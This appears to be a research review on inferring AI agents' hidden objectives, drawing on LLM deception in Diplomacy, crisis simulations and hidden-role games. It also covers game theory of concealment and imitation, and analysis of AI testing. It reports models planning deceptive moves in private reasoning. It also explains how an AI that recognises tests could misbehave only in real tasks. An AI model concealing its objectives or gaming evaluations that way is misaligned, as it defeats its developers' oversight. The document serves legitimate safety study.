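Newer language models can play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another checked them against the next set of orders. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2.

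The rates depended heavily on what the model had promised:

| Model | Not to interfere | To defend or not attack | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would limit their freedom, and broke those most often. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to keep. A model can often keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to support a unit it has to write one particular order correctly. The researchers counted failures to act as broken promises, and in their benchmark games the software rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Even a model that ignored all its promises would probably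 break more promises of support than of neutrality.

An observer could separate these explanations by comparing how often a model supports a unit after promising to do so with how often it does so in similar positions without a promise. If the two rates are the same, the promise has no effect on its moves. The observer should also exclude promises that the model tried to keep with an invalid order.

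About a third of the gap between Kimi K2's and Gemini's rates of broken promises comes from the kinds of promises they made. Nearly half of Kimi K2's promises were to join an attack, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. If Gemini had made Kimi K2's mix of promises and still broken each type as often as it did, its overall rate would have risen from about 34% to about 40%.

The judging adds further uncertainty. Duffy and colleagues had three differently configured copies of GPT-4o judge 50 messages, and the copies agreed 84% of the time. That is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance, and copies of one model may make the same mistakes.

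Breaking promises was not clearly linked to success. *AI Diplomacy*, a June 2025 article in the technology publication Every, reported that the models that did best learned to lie and betray. But in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, the models with the highest and lowest rates of broken promises, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 40.6 and 39.5, a difference well within the margins of error.

Turning off messages can show whether negotiation restrains a player. In the same benchmark, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them, a lead that could have been due to chance. Duffy and colleagues had suspected that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. The result fits that explanation, but Kimi K2 may just have benefited more from negotiating than o3 did.

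### When an agent chooses its signal and action together

In Diplomacy, time passes between a promise and the orders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, removed this gap in a simulated nuclear crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played national leaders in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action in the same step. The signal and the action could differ, but not because the model had changed its mind after hearing a reply.

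Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their signals in 72% to 75% of turns, and Gemini's did in 50%. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once the conflict reached the nuclear levels, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

Claude's private reasoning suggests that some of this was deliberate. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary of the study, Payne quotes Claude as writing that its opponent probably expected more restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this mistake. GPT-5.2, which saw only Claude's signals and actions, attributed the same habit to poor self-control. An outside observer who couldn't see the private reasoning could easily have made the same judgement.

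Even in this design, a mismatch could be innocent. Payne included an accident rule that occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one, and only the affected player knew. On turn 19 of one game, GPT-5.2 signalled an expanded nuclear campaign and chose exactly that action, but the rule turned it into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent saw a strike far beyond the signal. (A footnote in the paper describes the strike as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text attributes it to the accident rule.)

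Payne thinks GPT-5.2 exploited a reputation for restraint that it had built over 18 turns of that game. The signals and actions don't show that it planned this so far ahead. The game was about to end and GPT-5.2 was losing, which would have been reason enough to escalate even if its earlier restraint had been sincere. To show that it had planned the surprise, an observer would need to find the plan in its reasoning from earlier turns.

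GPT-5.2's apparent objective also differed between games with and without a deadline. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. Its median peak on the escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. Someone who had watched only the games without a deadline might have concluded that GPT-5.2 prioritized restraint over winning. It may instead have had both goals, or have used restraint as a strategy for winning in the end. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

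Claude's play also shows the risk of inferring a general goal from one game. According to Every's article, Claude often chose peace over victory in Diplomacy, and Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the three Claude models that played. In Payne's simulation, Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games.

*When Agents Lie* reports a more direct test of whether language models plan to break their word. Three models played six repeated games, and in each round the researchers recorded each model's private plan, public announcement and final action. When a model's action differed from its announcement, it had usually already planned the mismatch in private. In the games with the most deception, this was true of more than 90% of mismatches, so a later change of plan can explain few of them.

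But the same model was perfectly honest in some games and broke almost all of its announcements in others, which is hard to explain by a fixed preference for honesty or lying. The models also differed in whether they treated announcements as commitments or as non-binding talk. A model that treats them as non-binding may announce one action while planning another, without expecting anyone to believe the announcement.

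### What an agent leaves out

An agent can also mislead by saying nothing. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) had 15 language models play a two-player war game in which each side can hide its uranium stocks and win by launching a nuclear missile. Ricci used lists of keywords to compare each message with what the sender did in the same turn.

When a model built a missile silo, its message mentioned anything nuclear only 14% of the time. Models announced attacks in 22% of the turns in which they made them, and tank production in 41%. The lower rate for silos could mean that models were hiding them. It could also be that, with up to three actions in a turn and only one short message, a model left out the silo because it was writing about something else. Ricci concludes that the data don't show whether the models were concealing their silos or forgetting to mention them. An observer could test for concealment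 by having the opponent ask directly whether the model has a silo. A forgetful model should answer truthfully, while one that wants to hide the silo should deny it or avoid the question.

Boasts were even less informative. Near the end of a match, 28% of losers' messages contained a threat or a boast, compared with 27% of winners', so confident language was almost useless for telling who was ahead.

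The interpretation of a move can depend heavily on what the player believes. In one exchange, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, enough for a launch, and offered a draw. GLM 5.2, which had 11, accepted. DeepSeek actually had 24, so its claim may have been a bluff or a miscount. A win was worth three points and a draw only one, but DeepSeek couldn't see GLM 5.2's uranium. If it thought GLM 5.2 might be about to launch, taking the draw made sense for a player that cared only about points. An observer who could see both stockpiles might instead conclude that DeepSeek preferred peace, because it gave up a likely win when it was one unit short of being able to launch.

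### What bids reveal in bargaining

In a typical bargaining game, both sides know which deals are possible, but neither knows how much the other values each part. Bids are better evidence than talk because the other side may accept them, so a careless bid can leave the bidder with a bad deal. Most methods for learning from bids assume that people first give up what matters least to them.

A *frequency model* estimates priorities by counting. Suppose a job candidate and an employer are negotiating over salary (high or low), place of work (home or office) and starting month (June or May). The candidate makes four bids:

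| Bid | Salary | Place | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Home | June |
| 2 | High | Home | May |
| 3 | High | Office | June |
| 4 | High | Office | May |

The employer assumes that the opening bid contains the options the candidate likes best. It first gives the three issues equal weight, then adds 0.1 to an issue each time the candidate leaves it unchanged from one bid to the next, and finally rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The candidate left the salary unchanged three times, the place twice and the starting month never, so the weights become 0.42, 0.36 and 0.22.

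One way to measure accuracy is the correlation between the estimated and true values of all the possible deals, where 1 is perfect. If the candidate's true weights are 0.6 for salary, 0.4 for place and 0 for the starting month, the estimate scores 0.92. An employer that ignored the bids and kept the weights equal would score 0.80, so using the bids raises the score by only 0.12.

A *Bayesian model* uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the other side's possible preferences after each bid. This requires an assumption about how quickly the other side concedes. Koen Hindriks and Dmytro Tykhonov published a well-known version in 2008.

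Suppose the only issues are salary and starting month, and the candidate is equally likely to give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3 or the reverse. The candidate asks for a high salary and gives way completely on the starting month. This bid is worth 0.7 to a candidate who cares more about salary and 0.3 to one who cares more about the month. If the model predicts a bid worth about 0.8 at this stage, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the probability that salary matters more rises from 50% to 95%. But if it predicts faster concessions and a bid worth about 0.4, the probability falls from 50% to 27%.

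In the 2010s, Tim Baarslag and colleagues compared many of these models using negotiating programs with known preferences. The simple frequency models generally did better than the Bayesian ones. This is plausible because counting requires fewer assumptions about how fast the other side will concede.

### Feigned interest

Both kinds of model can fail if a player pretends to care about something. Lewis and colleagues found this behaviour in programs they trained to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in English (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). Each player scored points for the items it received, according to its own secret values. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, and some then practised against another program to earn more points.

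Some programs feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. Nobody designed them to do this. Their practice negotiations rewarded any tactic that led to better deals, but they could also have picked up the idea from the human negotiations.

Feigned interest would mislead the employer in the earlier example. Suppose the candidate, who doesn't care about the starting month, insists on June in all four bids while changing the salary once and the place of work twice. The frequency model gives the starting month the highest weight, 0.40, compared with 0.33 for salary and 0.27 for place. Its estimates have a correlation of 0.73 with the true values, which is worse than the 0.80 the employer would get by ignoring the bids.

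The employer can test the candidate by offering two final deals with the same salary. One allows work from home with a start in May, and the other requires office work with a start in June. If the estimated weights are right, the candidate should choose the June deal. If the interest in June is feigned, the candidate should choose to work from home, because choosing June would lose 0.4 of the total value at stake and gain nothing. Giving up June for a higher salary would be much weaker evidence of feigning, since a candidate who really wanted June might accept that trade too.

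A candidate who expects to negotiate with the same employer again might still choose June. The candidate would lose 0.4 now, but the employer would keep believing that June mattered, so the candidate could trade it away for something valuable in each later negotiation.

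## Allowing for an agent that knows it is being watched

A job candidate who insists on June to keep an employer misinformed chooses moves partly for their effect on the employer's beliefs. Earlier sections showed that some objectives look alike even when the agent hides nothing. An agent that gains from being misread can also make objectives look alike when they would normally lead to different moves. Game theorists have worked out how much such an agent can gain in some simple cases, and what an observer can do about it.

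### How much an informed player should reveal

In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied games that two players repeat many times and in which only one player knows the payoffs. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives an example in which an agent picks a row and an observer picks a column. A coin toss at the start assigns the agent objective A or objective B for the whole game. The agent gains the amount shown and the observer loses it.

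| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective A, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Objective A, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Objective B, Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Objective B, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Only the agent knows how the coin landed. Both players see every move, but the observer doesn't see the payoffs. Each player wants the best average result over a very long game.

Suppose the agent always plays the row that suits its objective, Top for A and Bottom for B. The observer learns the objective from the agent's first move. From then on, the observer plays Middle against A and Left against B, and the agent earns 0.

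Now suppose the agent ignores its objective when it picks a row. The observer still thinks A and B are equally likely. It would lose 2 on average by playing Left or Middle, but 0 by playing Right, where the 2 and the −2 cancel. The observer therefore plays Right, and the agent earns 0 again.

The agent does better by revealing part of what it knows. With objective A, it picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4. With objective B, it does the reverse. It then plays the row it picked in every round. When the observer sees Top, Bayes' rule gives the probability of A as

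0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75.

Seeing Top again adds no evidence, because an agent that started with Top repeats it under either objective. The observer therefore stays at 75% however long the game lasts, and the objective it considers more likely is wrong a quarter of the time.

This strategy's expected payoff is an average of the two sets of payoffs, with objective A's weighted by *p*, the observer's probability for A, and the other objective's by 1 − *p*. Left then gives the agent 4*p* and Middle gives 4(1 − *p*). Right gives 4*p* − 2 with Top and 2 − 4*p* with Bottom, so the agent prefers Top when *p* is above one half. The observer picks the column that gives the agent the least.

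| Probability of A | Left | Middle | Right, with the agent's better row | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The agent's strategy moves the observer's belief from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4. The averaged game has a value of 1 at both beliefs, so the agent earns 1 per round.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem generalises this. An informed agent can split the observer's belief into any set of beliefs that average out to the original one. In a long game, it can guarantee the highest average value that such a split gives, and the observer can prevent it from getting more. Whenever the agent's objective influences its move, the move shifts the observer's belief. A probability can't keep moving substantially forever, so these shifts eventually die away. After that, the agent plays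 almost the same way under either objective, so it can't get more than the value of the averaged game.

A shorter game gives the agent a greater advantage. In this example, its average over *T* rounds can exceed 1 by at most 4/√*T*, which is 0.4 for 100 rounds and 0.04 for 10,000. In a one-round game, the agent should play the row that suits its objective. This earns it 2 on average whatever the observer does, and the observer has no later round in which to use what it has learned. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) describe this as a trade-off between using private information now and concealing it to keep an advantage for later.

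After the first round, the observer can predict every move the agent will make, but its confidence about the agent's objective never exceeds 75%. That limit applies to an observer that knows the agent's strategy. An observer that doesn't know it can still limit its losses by keeping a running total of the agent's payoffs under each objective and choosing columns that keep both averages close to 1 or lower. For example, if the agent always plays Top, the observer can alternate between Middle and Right. The agent's payoffs are then 0 and 2 under A, and 4 and −2 under B, which average 1 in both cases.

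In some games, the agent has no reason to hide its objective. In another of Renault's examples, the agent loses nothing by acting openly but loses a quarter of a point a round if it plays the same way under both objectives, so its best strategy reveals its objective immediately. But in a third example, the agent does best by revealing nothing, and the observer's estimate stays at 50%.

### Learning an objective from an opponent

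*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies this theory to games in which each move also changes the situation. An attacker knows its own reward, while a defender starts with a probability for each possible reward. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

The defender can't update these probabilities with Bayes' rule because it doesn't know the attacker's strategy, and the attacker chooses its moves with the defender's inferences in mind. The researchers therefore have the defender keep one number for each possible reward, somewhat like the running totals above, and update it using only the moves and situations the defender has seen. Their algorithm computes an approximately optimal defence from these numbers.

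*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses an example of a thief and a guard to show the benefit of learning during play. In each of two rounds, the thief visits a museum or a gallery, and the guard chooses which one to watch. The thief gets the full value of a place if the guard is elsewhere and half if the guard is there. Old records show that the thief valued the gallery at 2/3 and the museum at 1/3, but these values have reversed. A guard who trusts the records watches the gallery twice, and the thief gets 2/3 at the museum each time, or 4/3 in total. A guard without the records tosses a coin in the first round, sees the thief go to the museum and watches it in the second. The thief gets 1/2 on average in the first round and 1/3 in the second, or 5/6 in total.

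Most of this difference comes from the outdated records. A guard with up-to-date records would watch the museum twice and limit the thief to 2/3. The calculation also assumes that the thief does not try to mislead the guard. A thief who visited the gallery first would earn 1/4 in that round and 2/3 at the unwatched museum in the next, for a total of 11/12.

The guard can reduce the thief's gain by trusting the first move a little less. Suppose that, with probability 7/8, the guard watches the place the thief visited first, and otherwise watches the other place. The thief then earns a total of 7/8 whether or not he feints. This guard does slightly worse than the more trusting one against a straightforward thief, but better against a deceptive one. Both do better than a guard who ignores the first move and tosses a coin both times, against whom the thief earns 1.

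The researchers also simulated attacks on randomly generated computer networks with six to ten nodes. In each round, the attacker tried to exploit weaknesses and the defender chose which ones to block. The attacker earned less against a defender that learned during the attack than against one that relied on a reward inferred from earlier attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker "can only deceive for so long" before it has to pursue its real target.

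That explanation is convincing when the objective requires a decisive act, such as reaching a database of payment details. It doesn't apply to the agent in Aumann and Maschler's game, which earns 1 per round without having to resolve the observer's uncertainty. The simulations also measured how well the defender limited the attacker's reward, and a defender can do that by protecting several possible targets at once, without establishing which one the attacker wants.

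### Imitating a different kind of agent

An agent can be even harder to identify if it consistently acts as if it had a different objective. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies this in leader-and-follower games like the patrol experiments described earlier.

In their example, rangers can patrol one of two areas and a poacher attacks one of them. The rangers' payoff is 1 for catching the poacher in area 1, 0.99 for catching the poacher in area 2, and −1 for choosing the wrong area. Being caught costs the poacher 1. There are two equally likely types of poacher, and the rangers know what each type would gain from a successful attack:

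| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Type A** | 3 | 1/3 |
| **Type B** | 1 | 1 |

If the rangers know the poacher is type A, they should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher. Gan and colleagues assume that an indifferent poacher does what the rangers prefer, since a tiny change in the patrols would make him strictly prefer that choice. The poacher therefore attacks area 1, and the rangers earn 1/2. If the rangers know the poacher is type B, they should divide their time equally between the two areas, which earns them 0.

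If poachers behaved honestly, the rangers could identify the type with one probe. When the rangers spend 60% of their time in area 1, type A prefers to attack area 1 and type B prefers area 2. But a type-A poacher has a reason to respond as type B would, because the rangers would then divide their time equally and attacking area 1 would earn the poacher 1 on average instead of 0. The imitator's record is identical to that of a real type B, so no statistical test of the record can distinguish them.

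The rangers can still make imitation unattractive by announcing in advance how they will patrol against each type, and by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time against a poacher who behaves like type B. A real type B then attacks area 2, so an imitator must do the same. A type A poacher who does this gets (1/3 − 1)/2 = −1/3, less than the 0 it gets by behaving honestly.

| Rangers' approach | Payoff against type A | Payoff against type B | Average |
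|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the true type | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Trusting the poacher's behaviour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allowing for imitation | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |

Giving up 0.005 against type B lets the rangers recover almost everything they would have lost to imitation. The poacher's behaviour also becomes informative again, because type A no longer gains by hiding its type.

This solution requires the rangers to know the possible types and to keep to their announced policy. It can also be hard to compute. Gan and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy when there are many types, unless P = NP, though the problem is manageable with a few types. If the leader can also randomise between commitments, it can quickly compute the best policy among those that make honesty every type's best choice. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas,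 Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis of imitation to followers that can imitate any payoffs, not just those of a listed type.

Imitation can sometimes benefit the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower that convincingly behaves as if it preferred mutual cooperation can persuade the leader to cooperate. The leader is then wrong about the follower's payoffs, but both players get −1 instead of the −2 they would get if neither cooperated.

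### When a false reputation wears out

Keeping up an imitation can lower an agent's payoff if the agent constantly has an incentive to do something else. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) examines how long a player can maintain a reputation for behaviour that isn't in its immediate interest.

The payoffs below come from an example in the paper, but the story of a repair shop and its customers is added here. The shop's payoff is listed first. The shop deals with a new customer in each round, and each customer knows how earlier repairs turned out.

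| | Customer trusts the shop | Customer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop works carefully** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Shop cuts corners** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cutting corners always earns the shop 1 more in the current round. If customers met the shop only once and knew that it cared only about profit, they wouldn't trust it, and it would earn 1. But customers think the shop may be one that always works carefully, so a profit-seeking shop can benefit for a while by imitating a careful one.

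Customers can see whether the shop's repairs last but not how carefully it works, and even a careful repair sometimes fails. Cripps and colleagues prove that, in this setting, customers will eventually become almost certain that a profit-seeking shop isn't the careful kind. If customers were practically sure that it was careful, one more failed repair would barely change their minds, so the shop could safely take less care. It would do so at least occasionally, and its repairs would fail slightly more often than a careful shop's. Over a long enough record, customers could tell the shop's type from that difference.

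"Eventually" may be a long time. Suppose careful repairs last 90% of the time and careless ones 60%. If the shop is careless on one job in ten, 87% of its repairs last, instead of 90%. Customers then need about 1,000 repairs on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the shop isn't always careful. If it is careless on one job in a hundred, they need more than 90,000. By then, the shop may have earned most of what its reputation was worth. Cripps and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule out large short-run gains. Earlier work by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had shown that a patient player can make such gains.

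The theorem has other limits. If the shop's type can change, for example when new owners take over, customers can never be sure that past evidence still applies, and a false reputation can recover. A false reputation can also last forever if customers see exactly what the shop does and a careful shop never cuts corners. One careless job would then expose the shop, so it has a strong reason never to do one.

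The same reasoning explains how the observer in Aumann and Maschler's game can stay at 75% forever. An agent with objective B that has been playing Top would gain by switching to Bottom when it expects Right. But the observer sees every move, and an agent with objective A would have no reason to switch, so switching would reveal objective B.

A false reputation can also last if the agent isn't tempted to abandon it. Once the rangers divide their time equally, the type-A poacher wants to attack area 1 anyway, so it loses nothing by continuing to imitate type B. The rangers' revised policy works by making the poacher give something up to keep imitating type B. An observer who hopes to identify an agent by watching it for longer should therefore check that the agent loses something each time it imitates another type.

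### When rational players can't predict each other

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that prediction can fail even if nobody is trying to imitate anyone. The example is matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose Heads or Tails, and A wants to match while B wants to differ. The prizes are snacks and drinks, and neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each.

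Suppose A thinks B will choose Heads half the time. If A even slightly prefers the prize for matching on Heads, and the options are otherwise equally good, A will always choose Heads. If B can predict this, B will always choose Tails, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both predictions can be right only if at least one player chooses at random, and a perfectly rational player does that only when its options are worth exactly the same. If each player's tastes can take any value within a range, the chance of an exact tie is zero.

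The theorem covers zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their moves, with a small random amount added to each payoff. The players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's actions. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rule they use and however much they care about the future. That player may forecast some rounds correctly, but their average error does not shrink to zero over time.

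This result concerns players who respond to each other's predictions. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may still see regular behaviour on average. For example, if each player responds to how often the other has chosen each side, their long-run frequencies approach those of an equilibrium. An observer could then estimate payoffs from the frequencies, as in the earlier game of Heads and Tails, without being able to predict the next move. In Aumann and Maschler's example, by contrast, the observer could predict the moves but not identify the objective.

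An outside observer loses this advantage once the agent knows the observer will act on its conclusions, because the observer then becomes another player.

### What makes concealment cheap or costly

An agent deciding whether to conceal its objective has to compare what it gives up while the observer is learning with what it gains afterwards. In the poacher example, suppose the rangers first run a series of probes in which they patrol area 1 with 60% probability. Type A would earn 0.6 per probe by attacking area 1 honestly but loses 0.2 by attacking area 2 as type B would, so imitation leaves it 0.8 worse off per probe. If the rangers then trust what they have seen, type A earns 1 in each later round, instead of the 0 it would earn after attacking honestly.

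Whether probes deter imitation therefore depends on the *horizon*, which is how long the agent can benefit after the probes. If only ten rounds follow, 13 probes are enough, because the agent loses 10.4 in total by imitating through them. If the later rounds continue indefinitely, deterrence depends on the stakes during the probes and on the agent's patience (its discount factor).

| Agent's discount factor | Probes needed if each costs the agent 0.8 | Probes needed if each costs it 8 |
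|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 81 | 12 |
| 0.999 | 811 | 118 |

Low-stakes probes are poor evidence about a patient agent, since it loses little by failing them on purpose. Raising the stakes helps, as long as the agent would lose something it values by failing. It loses nothing by refusing a large prize that it doesn't believe is real or couldn't keep. An observer also has to allow for uncertainty about the agent's patience, which may be as hard to infer as its objective.

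These calculations assume the agent knows when the probes end. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) considers a developer that wants to give an AI a task but fears the AI has a conflicting objective. The developer runs simulated copies of the task and prevents the AI from remembering earlier ones, so the AI can't tell whether the current task is real.

Suppose there are 99 tests for every real task, and the AI would gain 50 points by misbehaving in the real task but lose 1 point by misbehaving in a test. If it can't tell tests from the real task and misbehaves every time, it gains 50 and loses 99, so it does better to behave. If it can recognise 90% of the tests, it can behave well in those and misbehave in the rest, gaining 50 and losing only about 10. If it can recognise every test, it can misbehave only in the real task and lose nothing, however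 many tests are added.

Chen and colleagues show that with enough tests, the developer can, as reliably as desired, either catch a misaligned AI during testing or discourage it from misbehaving in the real task. Testing can still catch the AI even if it gets some clues about which tasks are real. But if the developer can't commit in advance to how it will use the results, testing helps only when the AI can't remember earlier tasks. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations now have to allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances, which would include recognising a test.

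Discouraging misbehaviour protects the developer but doesn't reveal the AI's objective. An AI that behaves well only because any task might be a test has the same record as one that wants to behave well. The developer can predict good behaviour from either while the AI is unsure whether it is being tested, but would need to know the AI's objective to predict what it will do once it is sure a task is real.

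## Measuring accuracy in games with assigned secret roles

Measuring how often a method infers objectives correctly requires knowing the right answers, which games with secret roles provide. In Werewolf (also called Mafia), Avalon and Blood on the Clocktower, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them. After the game, an observer can mark every accusation as right or wrong.

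### What a secret role shares with a goal from training

A liar in Diplomacy usually hides a plan, but a spy in Avalon hides a payoff that differs from the loyal players'. The spy benefits when others misread it, can imitate a loyal player, and has a partner to help. An AI agent with a concealed objective might have all of these advantages too.

Inferring objectives is also easier in these games because everyone knows which objectives are possible, and usually how many players have each one. Nobody has such a list for goals that arise in training, and an agent may have no hidden goal at all. A language model playing a spy has also read its goal in its instructions, whereas a goal from training might exist only as a tendency that the model never puts into words. Researchers can get closer to that case by training a model to pursue an objective they chose.

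Instructions can also make the behaviour artificial. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), in *LieCraft*, warn that a model that recognises a famous game may copy how people play it. A model may also be bad at hiding its assigned role. In their tests, models with up to 20 billion parameters struggled to play, and some announced that they were on the hostile side. Detecting such players is weak evidence that a method could detect a competent one.

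### Finding spies from moves alone

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepRole, a program that plays five-player Avalon. Three players belong to the resistance and two are spies, who know each other's identities. Players take turns proposing a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes openly on the proposal. If a majority approves, each team member secretly chooses success or failure. Resistance members must choose success, and one failure vote makes the mission fail. Everyone then sees the number of failure votes, but not who cast them.

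The spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, the resistance wins unless a spy called the Assassin then identifies Merlin, a resistance member who knows from the start who the spies are. Merlin therefore has to hide his role too, so secretive play isn't enough to identify a spy.

With five players, there are ten possible pairs of spies. For each pair, any of the other three players could be Merlin and either spy could be the Assassin, which makes 60 ways to assign the roles. DeepRole starts with equal probabilities for all 60 and updates them with Bayes' rule, using the probability of all five players' moves under each assignment. It also rules out any assignment that contradicts the record of the game.

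Suppose players 1 and 2 go on a mission and one failure vote appears. At least one of them must be a spy, which eliminates three of the ten pairs and 18 of the 60 assignments. Suppose also that a spy on a mission votes for failure 80% of the time. If exactly one team member is a spy, the probability of a single failure vote is 0.8. If both are, it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Applying Bayes' rule to the seven remaining pairs raises the probability of being a spy from 40% to 53% for each of players 1 and 2, and lowers it to 31% for each of the others.

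The open votes are also evidence. If spies approve teams containing a spy 80% of the time and resistance members approve them 50% of the time, then player 3's vote for this team raises the probability that player 3 is a spy from 31% to 42%.

DeepRole computes these move probabilities itself instead of learning them from people. It plays out the game many times and shifts each role's strategy towards moves that would have done better, a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. Avalon has at least 10⁵⁶ situations that a player could tell apart, so the program looks only part of the way ahead and uses neural networks to estimate who would win from there. It then assumes that the other players follow the strategies it has computed, much as the agent in the coin game assumed that its partner would act as it would. A later paper, *Hidden-Role Games* (2023), avoids the estimates by exactly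 solving several simplified versions of Avalon with up to six players.

Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole on a website for Avalon players. DeepRole sent no messages and ignored everyone else's. The table shows how often the fifth player's team won, depending on who the fifth player was.

| Fifth player's team | DeepRole joins four people | A person joins four people | DeepRole joins four copies of itself | A person joins four copies of DeepRole |
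|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Resistance** | 51.4% | 40.3% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| **Spies** | 67.4% | 59.7% | 65.6% | 57.8% |

DeepRole did better than a person in every comparison. However, it played only 37 games as a resistance member among four people, so its 11-point advantage in those games could be due to chance. Its 9-point advantage among copies of itself comes from thousands of games, but in those games its assumption about how the others play was almost exactly right.

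Winning takes more than identifying the spies, so the researchers tracked the probability that DeepRole gave to the true pair of spies. When it played with four people, this probability quickly approached 1 in games where three missions succeeded, but DeepRole had often drawn the wrong conclusion in games where three failed. Good inferences help missions succeed, so the results from the successful games overstate the method's overall accuracy. Still, the probability of the true pair also tended to rise when DeepRole only watched games between people, which shows that moves can reveal a good deal about a hidden role without conversation.

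### How often language models find the hidden players

Language models have to judge conversation as well as moves. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) ran games with three traitors and seven "faithful" players. Each night the traitors eliminated a faithful player, and each day everyone talked and voted to banish someone. The paper tested three models in ten games each, and all ten players in a game were copies of the same model.

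| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful players' votes that named a traitor | 56% | 55% | 10% |
| Faithful players' votes that named an innocent player | 44% | 45% | 90% |
| Traitors who survived to the end | 33% | 33% | 93% |

A faithful player who guessed at random in the first vote would name a traitor 37.5% of the time, since three of the eight other survivors are traitors. The first two models did better than that, but their results varied so much from game to game that ten games are too few to rule out luck. GPT-4o did far worse than guessing, so anyone who knew this could have treated its vote against a player as evidence that the player was innocent.

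Curvo's "deception effectiveness" measure is hard to interpret. All three models have a perfect score, which by the measure's formula means that every vote banished a faithful player. That can't be true of the two models that lost two thirds of their traitors.

In LieCraft, five models secretly choose at the start of each mission whether to be cooperators, who help the mission, or defectors, who sabotage it. They play cards, discuss the results and may accuse someone. Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models and ten themes, such as running a hospital or an electricity grid. Every player wants the most points, so a defector differs from a cooperator mainly in its plan for earning them.

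The choice of role depended heavily on the model and the theme. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected 5% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash defected 80% of the time. Claude defected in 24% of missions in the fantasy theme but almost never in the hospital one.

Olson and colleagues score accusations by how hard they are to get right. If *d* of the other four players are defectors, a cooperator gets 4/*d* for naming one, −(1 + *d*/4) for naming an innocent player, and 1 − *d*/2 for accusing nobody. If each player defects 28% of the time, the average across the models, random accusations would score about 0.1, never accusing anyone about 0.4, and perfect judgement about 2.5. The models averaged between about 1.1 and 1.7, so they were detecting defectors, though far from perfectly.

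But this score doesn't show how often they accused innocent players. Suppose there is one defector. A player who accuses the defector in half of its games and an innocent player in the other half scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.375. A player who accuses the defector in a quarter of its games and nobody in the rest never accuses an innocent player, but gets the same score, 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.375.

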